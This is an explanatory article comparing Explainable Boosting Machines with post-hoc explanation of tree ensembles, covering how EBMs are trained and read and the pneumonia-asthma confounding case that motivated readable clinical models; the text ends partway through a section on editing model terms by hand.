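# Explainable Boosting Machines compared with after-the-fact explanation of tree ensembles

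## Prediction from tabular data and the two routes to an explanation

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a machine-learning model for tabular data, such as a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. It learns one curve for each feature (an input column, such as age or blood pressure) and predicts by adding up the values from these curves, plus a few terms that combine two features. A person can therefore plot the whole model and read it. The usual alternative is a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Hundreds of trees are too many to read in practice, so people explain an ensemble's predictions afterwards with a separate method such as SHAP.

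Much of the argument over these two approaches concerns medicine, where doctors have to decide whether to act on a model's prediction. A typical task is to use measurements taken at admission to predict whether a hospital patient will die. Heart failure is a well-documented example.

### From one tree to hundreds

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions about the features, with a prediction at the end of each path. Fonarow, Adams and colleagues (2005), in *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in acutely decompensated heart failure*, built one from 33,046 stays in American hospitals. Their algorithm searched 39 variables for the variable and cutoff that best separated high-risk from low-risk patients, split the patients there, and repeated the search within each group. The finished tree has three questions. Is blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the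 kidneys filter poorly, at least 43 mg/dL? Is systolic blood pressure below 115 mm Hg? Is creatinine, another kidney marker, at least 2.75 mg/dL? In-hospital mortality ranged from 2.1% in the lowest-risk group to 21.9% in the highest-risk group.

*Predicting Mortality Risk in Patients with Acute Exacerbations of Heart Failure* (Ebell, 2007) applies the tree to a 72-year-old man with a urea nitrogen of 44, a systolic pressure of 108 and a creatinine of 1.8. The answers to the tree's questions are yes, yes and no, which gives a mortality risk of 12.4%. A doctor can do this at the bedside without a computer, and can also see that the tree is crude. With a urea nitrogen of 42, the same man would land on a different branch, and his age plays no part.

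Single trees are also unstable. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error on new cases. If many different trees are about equally good, it makes sense to grow many of them and combine their predictions.

That is a random forest. In the version that Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, set out, each tree gets its own random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and at each split the algorithm may choose only from a small random group of features. To classify a new patient, every tree casts one vote; to predict a number, the forest averages the trees. The randomness has a purpose, which an upper bound on the forest's error makes visible:

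error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, a measure of how reliably they get the right answer, and ρ is the average correlation between them. Trees that err on different patients cancel out one another's mistakes, so making them differ helps as long as each stays reasonably accurate. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose and used it to guide design. In practice, the gains were often large but uneven. *The Two Cultures* reports that a forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer dataset, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset.

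Gradient boosting also uses many trees, but it grows them in sequence and adds their outputs. The method in Friedman (1999), *Greedy Function Approximation*, is simplest when the aim is to minimise squared error. It starts by predicting the average outcome for every patient. It then subtracts each patient's prediction from their actual outcome to get the residual, or remaining error. It fits a small tree to the residuals, adds the tree's output to the prediction, recomputes the residuals and repeats.

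In the heart failure data, about 4.2% of patients died, so with death coded as 1 and survival as 0, the model would first predict 0.042 for every patient. A patient who died would have a residual of 0.958, and a survivor would have one of −0.042. If the first tree isolated the group with 21.9% mortality, the average residual there would be 0.177, and the model would add that amount to the prediction for each patient in the group. The second tree would then fit the remaining errors.

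After several hundred rounds of boosting, no one can follow the resulting model. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) illustrates this with a survey of household income. A single tree, which can be written out as four sentences, accounts for 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees accounts for 55%, but each tree is six questions deep and has up to 64 endpoints, so writing out the ensemble would take up to 32,000 sentences. Even the prediction for one person is hard to follow, because it combines a separate path through each of the 500 trees. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

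### Log-odds, curves and AUC

Medical researchers had a readable model long before any of this. Breiman described logistic regression as the de facto standard in medical journals for data on who survives and who does not. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Such a sum can be any number, whereas a probability p has to lie between 0 and 1, so the sum stands for the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

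log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's are the features, the β's are the weights, and β₀ is a constant. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −2 to about 12% and −4 to about 1.8%. Ebell's patient has a probability of 12.4%, which corresponds to log-odds just above −2.

One step up the log-odds scale always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on where the patient starts. Going from −4 to −3 raises the risk from 1.8% to 4.7%, while going from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%. The same rise in a curve on this scale can therefore mean three extra deaths per hundred patients or twenty-three. Boosted trees for yes/no outcomes also work on this scale. In Friedman's version, the trees add up to half the log-odds, and a formula then turns the total into a probability.

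Ebell also scored the 72-year-old with a points rule that a Canadian team had derived from a logistic regression. He gets one point for each year of age (72), one for each unit of urea nitrogen (44), one for each breath per minute (30) and 10 for low sodium, and loses 40 for his blood pressure. The total of 116 points corresponds to a 30.5% risk of death within 30 days. The tree's estimate of 12.4% is not directly comparable, because it covers only death during the hospital stay and comes from a registry in which about 4% of patients died in hospital, against 9% of the Canadian patients. Ebell added that the man only just fell into the rule's top risk band, so his real 30-day risk was probably somewhat lower.

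In the points rule, a year of age adds one point whether the patient is turning 41 or 81. Real risks are often less regular. *Risk-adjustment models for heart failure patients' 30-day mortality and readmission rates*, a study of hospital records and medical charts, found that the probability of death began to rise only after the age of 70 to 80, and that creatinine between 0.8 and 1.1 mg/dL was associated with lower risk. A straight line cannot represent a risk that stays flat for decades and then rises, or one that dips in the middle of the range.

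A generalized additive model (GAM), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed, deals with this by putting a curve where logistic regression has a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a shape function, which gives one feature's contribution at each of that feature's values. It can bend, jump or level off to fit the data. Because the model only adds these contributions, a plot of f₁ shows the first feature's entire effect on the log-odds for every patient.

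However, a plain GAM cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the heart failure tree, for example, creatinine matters only for patients with high urea nitrogen and low blood pressure. A plain GAM adds the same amount for a creatinine of 3 whatever the patient's other values are. The modeller can allow for interactions between pairs of features by adding functions of two features, each of which can be drawn as a heat map. An EBM is a GAM fitted by boosting small trees, usually with some of these pairwise functions.

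Researchers most often compare such models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the study of records and charts, a model that used only hospital discharge records had an AUC of 0.73 for death within 30 days, and adding clinical details from the charts raised it to 0.84.

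The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk. Halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, even if every prediction is then far too low. The AUC also depends on who is in the test sample. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of readable models, cites an example from fertility medicine in which a large number of "obvious" cases inflated the reported figure.

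### Building a readable model or explaining an unreadable one

Rudin and colleagues define a black-box model as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. By this definition, even a three-question decision tree is a black box to everyone outside the company that refuses to publish it.

One way to get an explanation is to restrict the model before training it. Rudin and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem: among the models of a permitted form, find the one that minimises

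average error on the data + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of endpoints, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the modeller would give up for a smaller tree. For a GAM, interpretability comes mostly from restricting the model to sums of curves. The result is a glass-box (or intrinsically interpretable) model, one whose own parts can fully explain how it predicts.

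The other way is to train whatever predicts best and then use a separate method to explain the finished model's behaviour, which is called post-hoc explanation. This approach is as old as the ensembles. Breiman's forest paper estimated how much each variable mattered, because many users would need some understanding of the "black box". Friedman supplied tools for interpreting boosted trees, and the abstract of the published version, Friedman (2001), *Greedy function approximation*, calls the procedures "interpretable". SHAP, a later post-hoc method, divides a prediction among the features.

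In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) count EBMs among the intrinsically interpretable models. They describe a post-hoc explanation as an approximation that may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and say that a glass-box model guarantees an exact explanation. That guarantee covers only the arithmetic, meaning that the curves add up to the prediction. A reader may still misunderstand the curves, and the curves may still be wrong about patients.

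The same set of rules can be a glass-box model or a post-hoc explanation, depending on how it is used. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 500-tree income model. The rules alone accounted for 50% of the variation, compared with 55% for the full ensemble. They are a glass-box model if they replace the ensemble, but a post-hoc explanation if the ensemble still makes the predictions and the rules are used to explain them. That explanation will be wrong wherever the rules and the ensemble disagree.

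Explanations also differ in scope. An explanation of a whole model, such as the complete tree or the full set of a GAM's curves, covers how it treats all patients. An explanation of a single prediction covers one patient. It might be the path that led the 72-year-old to 12.4%, or the few numbers that a GAM would add up for him. In a glass-box model, the explanation of a prediction can be read directly from that of the whole model, but an ensemble usually needs separate calculations for the two. A ranking of an ensemble's features by average importance can badly mislead a doctor about a particular patient, because a feature that hardly matters in most cases may determine that patient's prediction.

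It is also easy to mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease. In the late 1970s, Breiman grew a tree to predict delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's assembled judges. One of the splits was on District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But the tree did not show why cases there took longer, and a heavier caseload would have produced the same split.

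A 2020 post on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that Breiman's two cultures are both styles of descriptive modelling, one interpretable and the other not, and that neither is causal. The heart failure tree isn't causal either. It shows that patients with high urea nitrogen are likely to die, but it gives no reason to think that lowering their urea nitrogen would save them. So a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what the model computes, can still be a poor guide to treatment.

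People who build and use clinical models disagree about which route to take, and some doubt that either matters much. Rudin and colleagues hold that high-stakes decisions call for a readable model wherever one is possible, rather than a black box with an explanation attached. Breiman advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. Others would rely on testing and let doctors use a model that predicts well on new patients and improves their care in trials, whether or not anyone can read it.

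## How an Explainable Boosting Machine is trained and read

Hastie and Tibshirani proposed GAMs in the 1980s, about three decades before the EBM. They fitted each curve as a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. An EBM's training algorithm instead builds each curve from thousands of tiny decision trees, then discards the trees and keeps a table of values for each feature.

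### From splines to boosted trees

Fitting a GAM involves a circular problem. To learn the curve for age, the algorithm has to know how much of each patient's risk the other features explain, and it needs the age curve to work that out. The classic answer is backfitting. The algorithm starts with every curve flat at zero, fits the first curve to the outcome, fits the second to whatever the first left unexplained, and so on. It then throws away the first curve, refits it to what all the others leave unexplained, and keeps going round until the curves settle. To stop a spline from chasing noise, the modeller can minimise

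error + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

where the integral measures how wiggly the curve is. A large λ forces the curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the data closely.

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) compared splines with trees on twelve datasets. The best method was gradient boosting with trees of two to four leaves, where each boosting step averaged 100 trees grown on random resamples of the data. Its error was on average about 5% lower than that of spline GAMs. Tree size had a large effect. On the five real regression datasets, with the splines' average error set to 1.00, boosted trees with two leaves had an error of 0.98 and those with sixteen had 1.36. Averaging over resamples lowered these to 0.96 and 1.09.

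Splines did worse than trees partly because some real effects are abrupt. Water freezes at one temperature, and doctors may start a treatment when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Trees can reproduce such jumps, which splines smooth over. But the tree-based curves look rougher, and Lou and colleagues conceded that readers may find the smooth ones more appealing.

These models still had no interactions. A year later, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added a limited number of two-feature terms and a fast way to choose them. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), then applied the method to hospital data, including records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each. The name "Explainable Boosting Machine" arrived with a free software package from Microsoft, which Nori, Jenkins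 and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe as containing the first implementation. For a yes/no outcome, the full model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum runs over all the features and the second over a chosen list of feature pairs. When the outcome is a number, the left-hand side is usually the prediction itself. For example, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) used an EBM to set a wind farm's output, and each term adds or subtracts power directly.

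### Learning the curves one feature at a time

In outline, and for a single random sample of the patients, the original training procedure goes like this:

```
sort each feature's values into bins
β₀ ← log-odds of the overall death rate;  every curve fⱼ ← 0

repeat until error on held-out patients stops falling:
    for each feature j in turn:
        r ← outcome − predicted probability, for every patient
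        T ← tiny tree that predicts r from feature j alone
        fⱼ ← fⱼ + learning rate × T

freeze the curves; rank all pairs on r; keep the top K

repeat until error on held-out patients stops falling:
    for each kept pair (j, k) in turn:
        update fⱼₖ in the same way, with trees that use j and k

move one-feature effects out of the pairs; centre every term at zero
```

The bins hold roughly equal numbers of patients. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins in 2013, which let them store each value in a single byte. According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* documentation, the software now allows up to 1,024 bins for a feature's own curve and 64 for each feature in a pair, and treats missing values separately. Two patients in the same bin are treated as identical on that feature, so the bins limit how detailed a curve can be. This hardly matters for age in whole years, because the pneumonia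 patients ranged from 18 to 106 and each year can have its own bin.

Boosting then proceeds much as in Friedman's method, except that each tree may use only one feature. Suppose that 10% of patients died, so every patient's prediction starts at log-odds of −2.20, and that the next tree uses age. By default the tree has two endpoints, so it makes a single cut. Say the best cut is at 70, a third of the patients are older than that, and 16% of them died, against 7% of the rest. The average residual among the older patients is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. Dividing it by p(1 − p), here 0.09, converts it into a step of 0.67 on the log-odds scale.

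The algorithm takes only a small part of that step. It multiplies 0.67 by the learning rate, currently 0.015 for yes/no outcomes, and raises the age curve by the result, 0.01, for everyone over 70. Their predicted risk goes from 10.0% to 10.1%. For everyone else, the curve falls by 0.005. The algorithm then uses the updated residuals to adjust the curve for the next feature, and returns to age after the last one.

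These tiny steps determine how two features share the credit when they carry the same information, as urea nitrogen and creatinine partly do. The extreme case is two identical columns. Call the learning rate η. At each visit, the column that goes first accounts for a fraction η of the effect still unexplained, and its twin then accounts for a fraction η of the remainder. Over many rounds, the first column's share of the total comes to

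1 / (2 − η)

With η = 1, the first column gets the whole effect and the identical column's curve stays flat. With η = 0.015, the effect splits 50.4% to 49.6%, which is why Nori and colleagues could write that the order of the features does not matter. But the even split results from the training procedure and doesn't show which of the two measurements is medically important.

Rotation also gives every feature a curve, useful or not, so an EBM for 300 features has at least 300 terms. An ordinary boosted ensemble, by contrast, can ignore an irrelevant column, as Brandon Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*.

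The current software no longer follows this scheme strictly. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, the default since February 2024 has included greedy steps, which update whichever feature looks most useful at the time. The default is ten greedy steps for each step in rotation. Also by default, the rotation steps only re-measure how useful each feature is and do not change the curves. Pure rotation produces a near-even split between identical columns, but the current design alone does not guarantee one. Setting the greedy ratio to zero restores something close to the older behaviour. The package's overview, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still describes pure rotation, as do many papers that use the method.

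The same release switched on smoothing. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* explains that the algorithm picks the early trees' cut points at random instead of searching for the best ones. For yes/no outcomes, this phase lasts 75 rounds. InterpretML warns that greedy steps and smoothing can both change the finished graphs, so two EBMs trained on the same data with different versions of the software may have different graphs.

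### Averaging, tables and a common zero

The software sets aside 15% of the patients and stops training when the error on them has not improved for 100 rounds, or after 50,000 rounds at most. It trains 14 versions this way, each with a different random division of the patients, and averages them. This "outer bagging" makes the result depend less on any one division, and the spread among the 14 versions is used to draw the error bars on the graphs.

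Averaging doesn't make an Explainable Boosting Machine harder to read, because the average of 14 age curves is one age curve, whereas the average of 14 large decision trees isn't a tree that anyone could follow. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of averaging for pneumonia, but InterpretML's developers now report no observable benefit beyond 14. The averaging inside each boosting step, which had helped in 2012, is off by default. Turning it on with the recommended 20 resamples typically makes training about twenty times slower.

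The trees are then replaced by tables. A tree that cuts age at 70 is a step function, with one value below the cut and another above it. The sum of a thousand such trees is also a step function, which a table can store in full with one number per bin. In the 500-tree income model of Liu and colleagues, one tree could split on several features in a row, so no set of one-feature tables could replace the model.

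The data do not determine the height of each curve, because adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from β₀ would leave every prediction unchanged. By convention, modellers shift each curve until its average over the training patients is zero and move the difference into β₀. Zero on the graph therefore means the average contribution of that feature, not "healthy" or "no effect". Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and their asthma term is −0.25. The other 90% must then get about +0.03 to bring the average to zero, even though they have nothing that would raise their risk.

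The difference between two points on a curve is easier to interpret than the height of either one. In the pneumonia model, the age term is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those of 85 and over. This difference of 0.60 means that the older patients' odds of death are about 1.8 times as high, if the patients are otherwise the same and no pair term involving age applies. When a model has many terms, the software can sort them by importance. Lou and colleagues measured importance by the standard deviation of each term across the patients, so a curve with large swings ranks low if those swings affect very few patients.

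### Choosing the pairs

With 46 features there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, and fitting a detailed heat map for each would take a lot of computation. Lou and colleagues therefore devised FAST, a score that is quick to compute for each pair. It uses the residuals left after the one-feature curves are finished, so whatever age and urea nitrogen each explain separately has already been removed.

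For each pair, FAST makes one cut on each feature, which divides the patients into four quadrants. The prediction in each quadrant is simply the average residual there. The algorithm tries every combination of the two cuts and keeps the one that removes the most squared error. For a given pair of cuts, the amount removed is

S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂ + S₃²/n₃ + S₄²/n₄

where S is the sum of the residuals in a quadrant and n is the number of patients in it. Imagine 400 patients, 100 in each quadrant. The average residual is +0.05 for the old with high urea nitrogen and for the young with low, and −0.05 for the other two groups. Old and young patients each average zero, and so do patients with high and low urea nitrogen, so no change to either curve at these cuts would help. Yet each quadrant contributes 5²/100 = 0.25, and the pair scores 1.0. A pair whose quadrants all average zero would score nothing.

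Computing the score requires only sums and counts, so after one pass through the data for a pair, the algorithm can test all the cuts from running totals without going back to individual patients. In an experiment with 10,000 artificial cases and ten features, FAST ranked every pair in under a second once the curves were ready. The most accurate competing method, Grove, took almost a week.

FAST lost little accuracy in that trial. The artificial formula contained 11 true pairs, and FAST ranked ten of them above all the false ones, while Grove found all 11. In a harder test with 100 features, 4,950 possible pairs and a thousand planted interactions, FAST needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair outranks every false one. Few clinical datasets are that large. A pair on an EBM's list is therefore a good candidate for an interaction,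 but the absence of a pair is weak evidence that the two features don't interact.

Correlated features can also lead FAST to pick false pairs. When Lou and colleagues made one feature a near-copy of another, with a correlation of 0.95, FAST could pick a pair containing the copy. The harm was limited because FAST also picked the true pair, and the false pair's weight shrank quickly during boosting.

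The number of pairs to keep is a matter of judgement. Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data) to set it, and kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs, for a total of 56 terms. According to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the software included no pairs by default until January 2021 and ten after that. The current default for yes/no outcomes is three times the number of features, which would give the pneumonia model 138 pairs and 184 terms. According to InterpretML, more pairs tend to improve accuracy, but too many make the model harder to interpret. Its suggested approach is to start with more pairs than one wants and drop the least important. Anyone who trains an EBM with the default settings should probably check how many heat maps it has before calling it readable.

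### Separating an interaction from its main effects

Once the list is fixed, boosting fits the chosen pairs to the residuals while the one-feature curves stay frozen. Each pair becomes a table of up to about 64 × 64 cells, which the software draws as a heat map. But a pair's table can contain effects that belong to just one of its features. If the whole "over 70" row of an age-and-urea table is 0.2 too high, that is an age effect, and moving the 0.2 to the age curve would change the graphs without changing any predictions.

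Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, resolve the ambiguity with a procedure called purification, which moves as much as possible out of the pairs and into the single-feature curves. A deliberately exaggerated table, with equal numbers of patients in its four cells, shows the arithmetic:

| Pair term before purification | Low urea nitrogen | High urea nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or under | −0.20 | 0.00 |
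| Over 70 | 0.00 | +0.60 |

The overall average is 0.10, which goes into β₀. The "over 70" row averages 0.30, or 0.20 above the overall figure, so the age curve rises by 0.20 for older patients and falls by 0.20 for younger ones. The columns work out the same way for urea nitrogen. What remains is the interaction alone:

| Pair term after purification | Low urea nitrogen | High urea nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
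| 70 or under | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Over 70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Every row and column now averages zero. For an older patient with high urea nitrogen, the pieces still add up to 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. When the cells contain unequal numbers of patients, the averages have to be weighted and the subtraction repeated until the values stop changing. Purification matters to a reader because the pair otherwise looks like a strong combined danger, when most of that danger comes from two separate effects.

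### One patient, added up

Take a small invented EBM for death from pneumonia, with three features and one pair. The patient is 86, has a blood urea nitrogen of 60 mg/dL and has asthma. The model looks up one number for each term:

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Risk at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline β₀ | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Urea nitrogen 60 | +0.60 | −1.25 | 22.3% |
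| Asthma | −0.25 | −1.50 | 18.2% |
| Age and urea nitrogen together | +0.10 | −1.40 | 19.8% |

The last step converts −1.40 into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.40) = 0.198

No other part of the model contributes to the 19.8%, so a doctor with the graphs and a calculator could reproduce it. According to the InterpretML documentation, the real software's predictions can be reproduced the same way, by adding a patient's term scores to the baseline and converting the total. The software shows the contributions as a bar chart, and in this example urea nitrogen would be the largest influence after the baseline.

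Each contribution is fixed only on the log-odds scale, so its size in percentage points depends on the order of the rows. In the table, asthma appears to lower the risk by about four points. If asthma were listed right after the baseline, it would appear to lower the risk by about two points, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

The minus sign for asthma may surprise a doctor, but Caruana and colleagues found the same direction in their real data, where asthmatic patients had received more aggressive care.

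### What the form rules out, and what it costs

Three features make three possible pairs, and the invented model includes only one of them. It has no term for asthma and age together, so asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.25 whether the patient is 30 or 90. Like a plain GAM, an EBM cannot represent an interaction between two features if it has no term for that pair.

An Explainable Boosting Machine leaves out effects that depend on three features at once unless someone adds them. The heart failure tree contained one such effect, in which creatinine mattered only for patients with both high urea nitrogen and low blood pressure. Pairwise terms can often approximate these effects closely. Suppose that having all three conditions truly adds 0.80 to the log-odds, that any other combination adds nothing, and that the eight possible combinations are equally common. The best least-squares fit with only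 single-feature curves assigns 0.40 to patients with all three conditions. Including all three pairs raises this to 0.70, with an error of 0.10 for each of the other seven groups. Pairs miss some three-way patterns completely, such as a risk that rises only when an odd number of the three conditions is present, but it is hard to think of a disease that behaves like that.

Since late 2022, users have been able to specify terms that combine three or more features by hand, but the software does not search for them. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms, a model with such terms cannot be explained exactly as a whole, because a function of three features does not fit on a flat heat map, but the explanation of each prediction stays exact.

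An EBM is somewhat slower to train than similar methods, according to Nori and colleagues. Each step may use only one feature or one pair, so the algorithm needs a great many steps, and it repeats them for all 14 divisions of the data. Training is still practical at scale. On its main GitHub page, the InterpretML project reports fitting datasets of 100 million rows in several hours.

Prediction is very quick. The 56-term pneumonia model needs 56 lookups and some addition, while the 500-tree income model needs up to 3,000 yes/no tests for each person. Adding terms makes an EBM slower and harder to read. Greenwell fitted an EBM to an insurance dataset with 85 features and got 162 terms, 77 of them pairs, under the defaults of the time, whereas today's default would produce 340 terms.

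Other methods learn models of the same additive form. Spline GAMs are still widely used and are very fast to fit on small datasets. Neural additive models learn each curve with a small neural network, and the original version did not include feature pairs. NODE-GAM, by Chang and colleagues, uses a network of soft, adjustable decision trees, with gates that gradually restrict each tree to one or two features. It selects pairs during training, without a separate step like FAST, and can learn from records with unknown outcomes before training on those with known outcomes. Readers can use the resulting curves and heat maps as they would an EBM's, although different methods can produce noticeably different curves from the same data.

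## The case for models that can be read directly

The best-known advocates of readable models are Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who helped develop the EBM, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Caruana bases his case on medical records. Models trained on them learn patterns that are true of past patients but dangerous as a guide to treating new ones, and people can remove only the patterns they can see. Rudin argues more generally that nobody should trust after-the-fact explanations of a black box, and that high-stakes decisions rarely if ever need one.

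### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is safer for people at low risk. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured each model's error rate as the share of patients it predicted to survive who in fact died. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, the error rate was below 1.5%, and the eight models' rates were within one percentage point of one another.

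One of the eight was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule predicted low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so the program could give the fatal error more weight. With equal weights, the rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly but called almost everyone low risk. With the fatal error weighted 30 times as heavily, they classified only 45% correctly, but just 15 of the 1,521 patients they called low risk died, a 1% death rate that was about what the project's doctors had asked for.

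Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner unexpectedly linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. Doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals would have admitted them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. This fast, aggressive care had apparently cut their death rate below that of other patients.

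This is confounding by treatment, in which a dangerous condition looks safe because doctors gave more aggressive treatment to the patients who had it. The pattern was correct for the patients in the records, but a model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk might have led doctors to send them home, without the care that had kept such patients alive. Ambrosino and colleagues had pointed out in 1995 that their records covered only people in hospital, so any model trained on them assumed that patients who did well there would do equally well at home.

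Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had gone to the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on them. Caruana makes this point in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* and adds that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to predict who will die given the care that hospitals provide, and asthmatic patients will keep receiving that care.

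The team's most accurate model was a neural network. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers were sure it had learned the asthma pattern too, since it had trained on the same data. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they could not search the network for similar faults. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned to send them home, and no one would have noticed. So the team rejected it and used readable models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but that fault was a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

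Choosing logistic regression over the neural network only slightly reduced predictive performance on these patients, because the eight models performed similarly. The loss would have been larger on another pneumonia dataset, where the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77.

A readable rule for pneumonia also came from data on 14,199 inpatients. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* gives points for age, coexisting diseases and other findings, and sorts patients into five risk classes. Its developers checked it on 38,039 more inpatients and on another 2,287 people, some of whom had been treated at home, a group missing from the original data.

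The asthma story is widely told, but parts of it rest on thin evidence. The 1995 paper on the rule learner lists asthma among the inputs but does not print the rule, so the details come from Caruana's accounts two decades later. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, whereas the 2017 version presents this as the doctors' probable explanation. The data cannot confirm this explanation because the 46 features include no record of treatment. Cooper and colleagues note that the database did not distinguish a patient without asthma from one whose chart did not mention it. If busy staff recorded old conditions less fully for the sickest patients, asthma would look protective for that reason too.

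### What the 2015 model added

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues applied the method that became the EBM to the same 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, later estimated from these records that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds.

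The 2015 paper suggests the same cause for all three cases, and proposes editing the chest pain and lung disease terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease to the list. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team at the time knew only about the asthma pattern. This is good evidence that they were right to worry about unseen faults. It also means that a readable model can fail to reveal faults, since the rules were readable too.

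A reader also has to know what a column contains to interpret its curve. The 2015 paper calls one of its 46 features "history of chest pain". In the 1997 list of the same 46 variables, the matching entry is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If these are the same column, the benefit may have little to do with long-standing heart patients being familiar with the health system. People may have gone to hospital early in the illness because of the pain.

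The graphs were more clearly useful for finding oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range and that 91% had a rate of zero. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Cooper and colleagues had explained this in a note to a table in 1997, but the strange curve brought it to the later team's attention.

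Models get harder to read as they grow. The other model in the 2015 paper, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues presented it one patient at a time rather than whole, sorting the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all drugs, most of them used in or alongside chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by 4.7.

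That explanation is exact, but it covers only one patient. The Pittsburgh team had worried about faults in the neural network that no one had thought to look for, and finding such faults requires going through the whole model. Few people will examine all 4,456 graphs. Sorting them by overall importance helps, but a term that endangers a small group of patients may rank low.

### Repairing a model by hand

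Since an EBM is a sum, an editor can change one term and leave the rest alone. The invented model of the previous section gave an 86-year-old with asthma a 19.8% risk of death, with −0.25 of the total coming from asthma. Changing that number has the following effect:

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25, as learned | −1.40 | 19.8% |
| 0, effect removed | −1.15 | 24.0% |
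| +0.25, redrawn as a danger | −0.90 | 28.9% |

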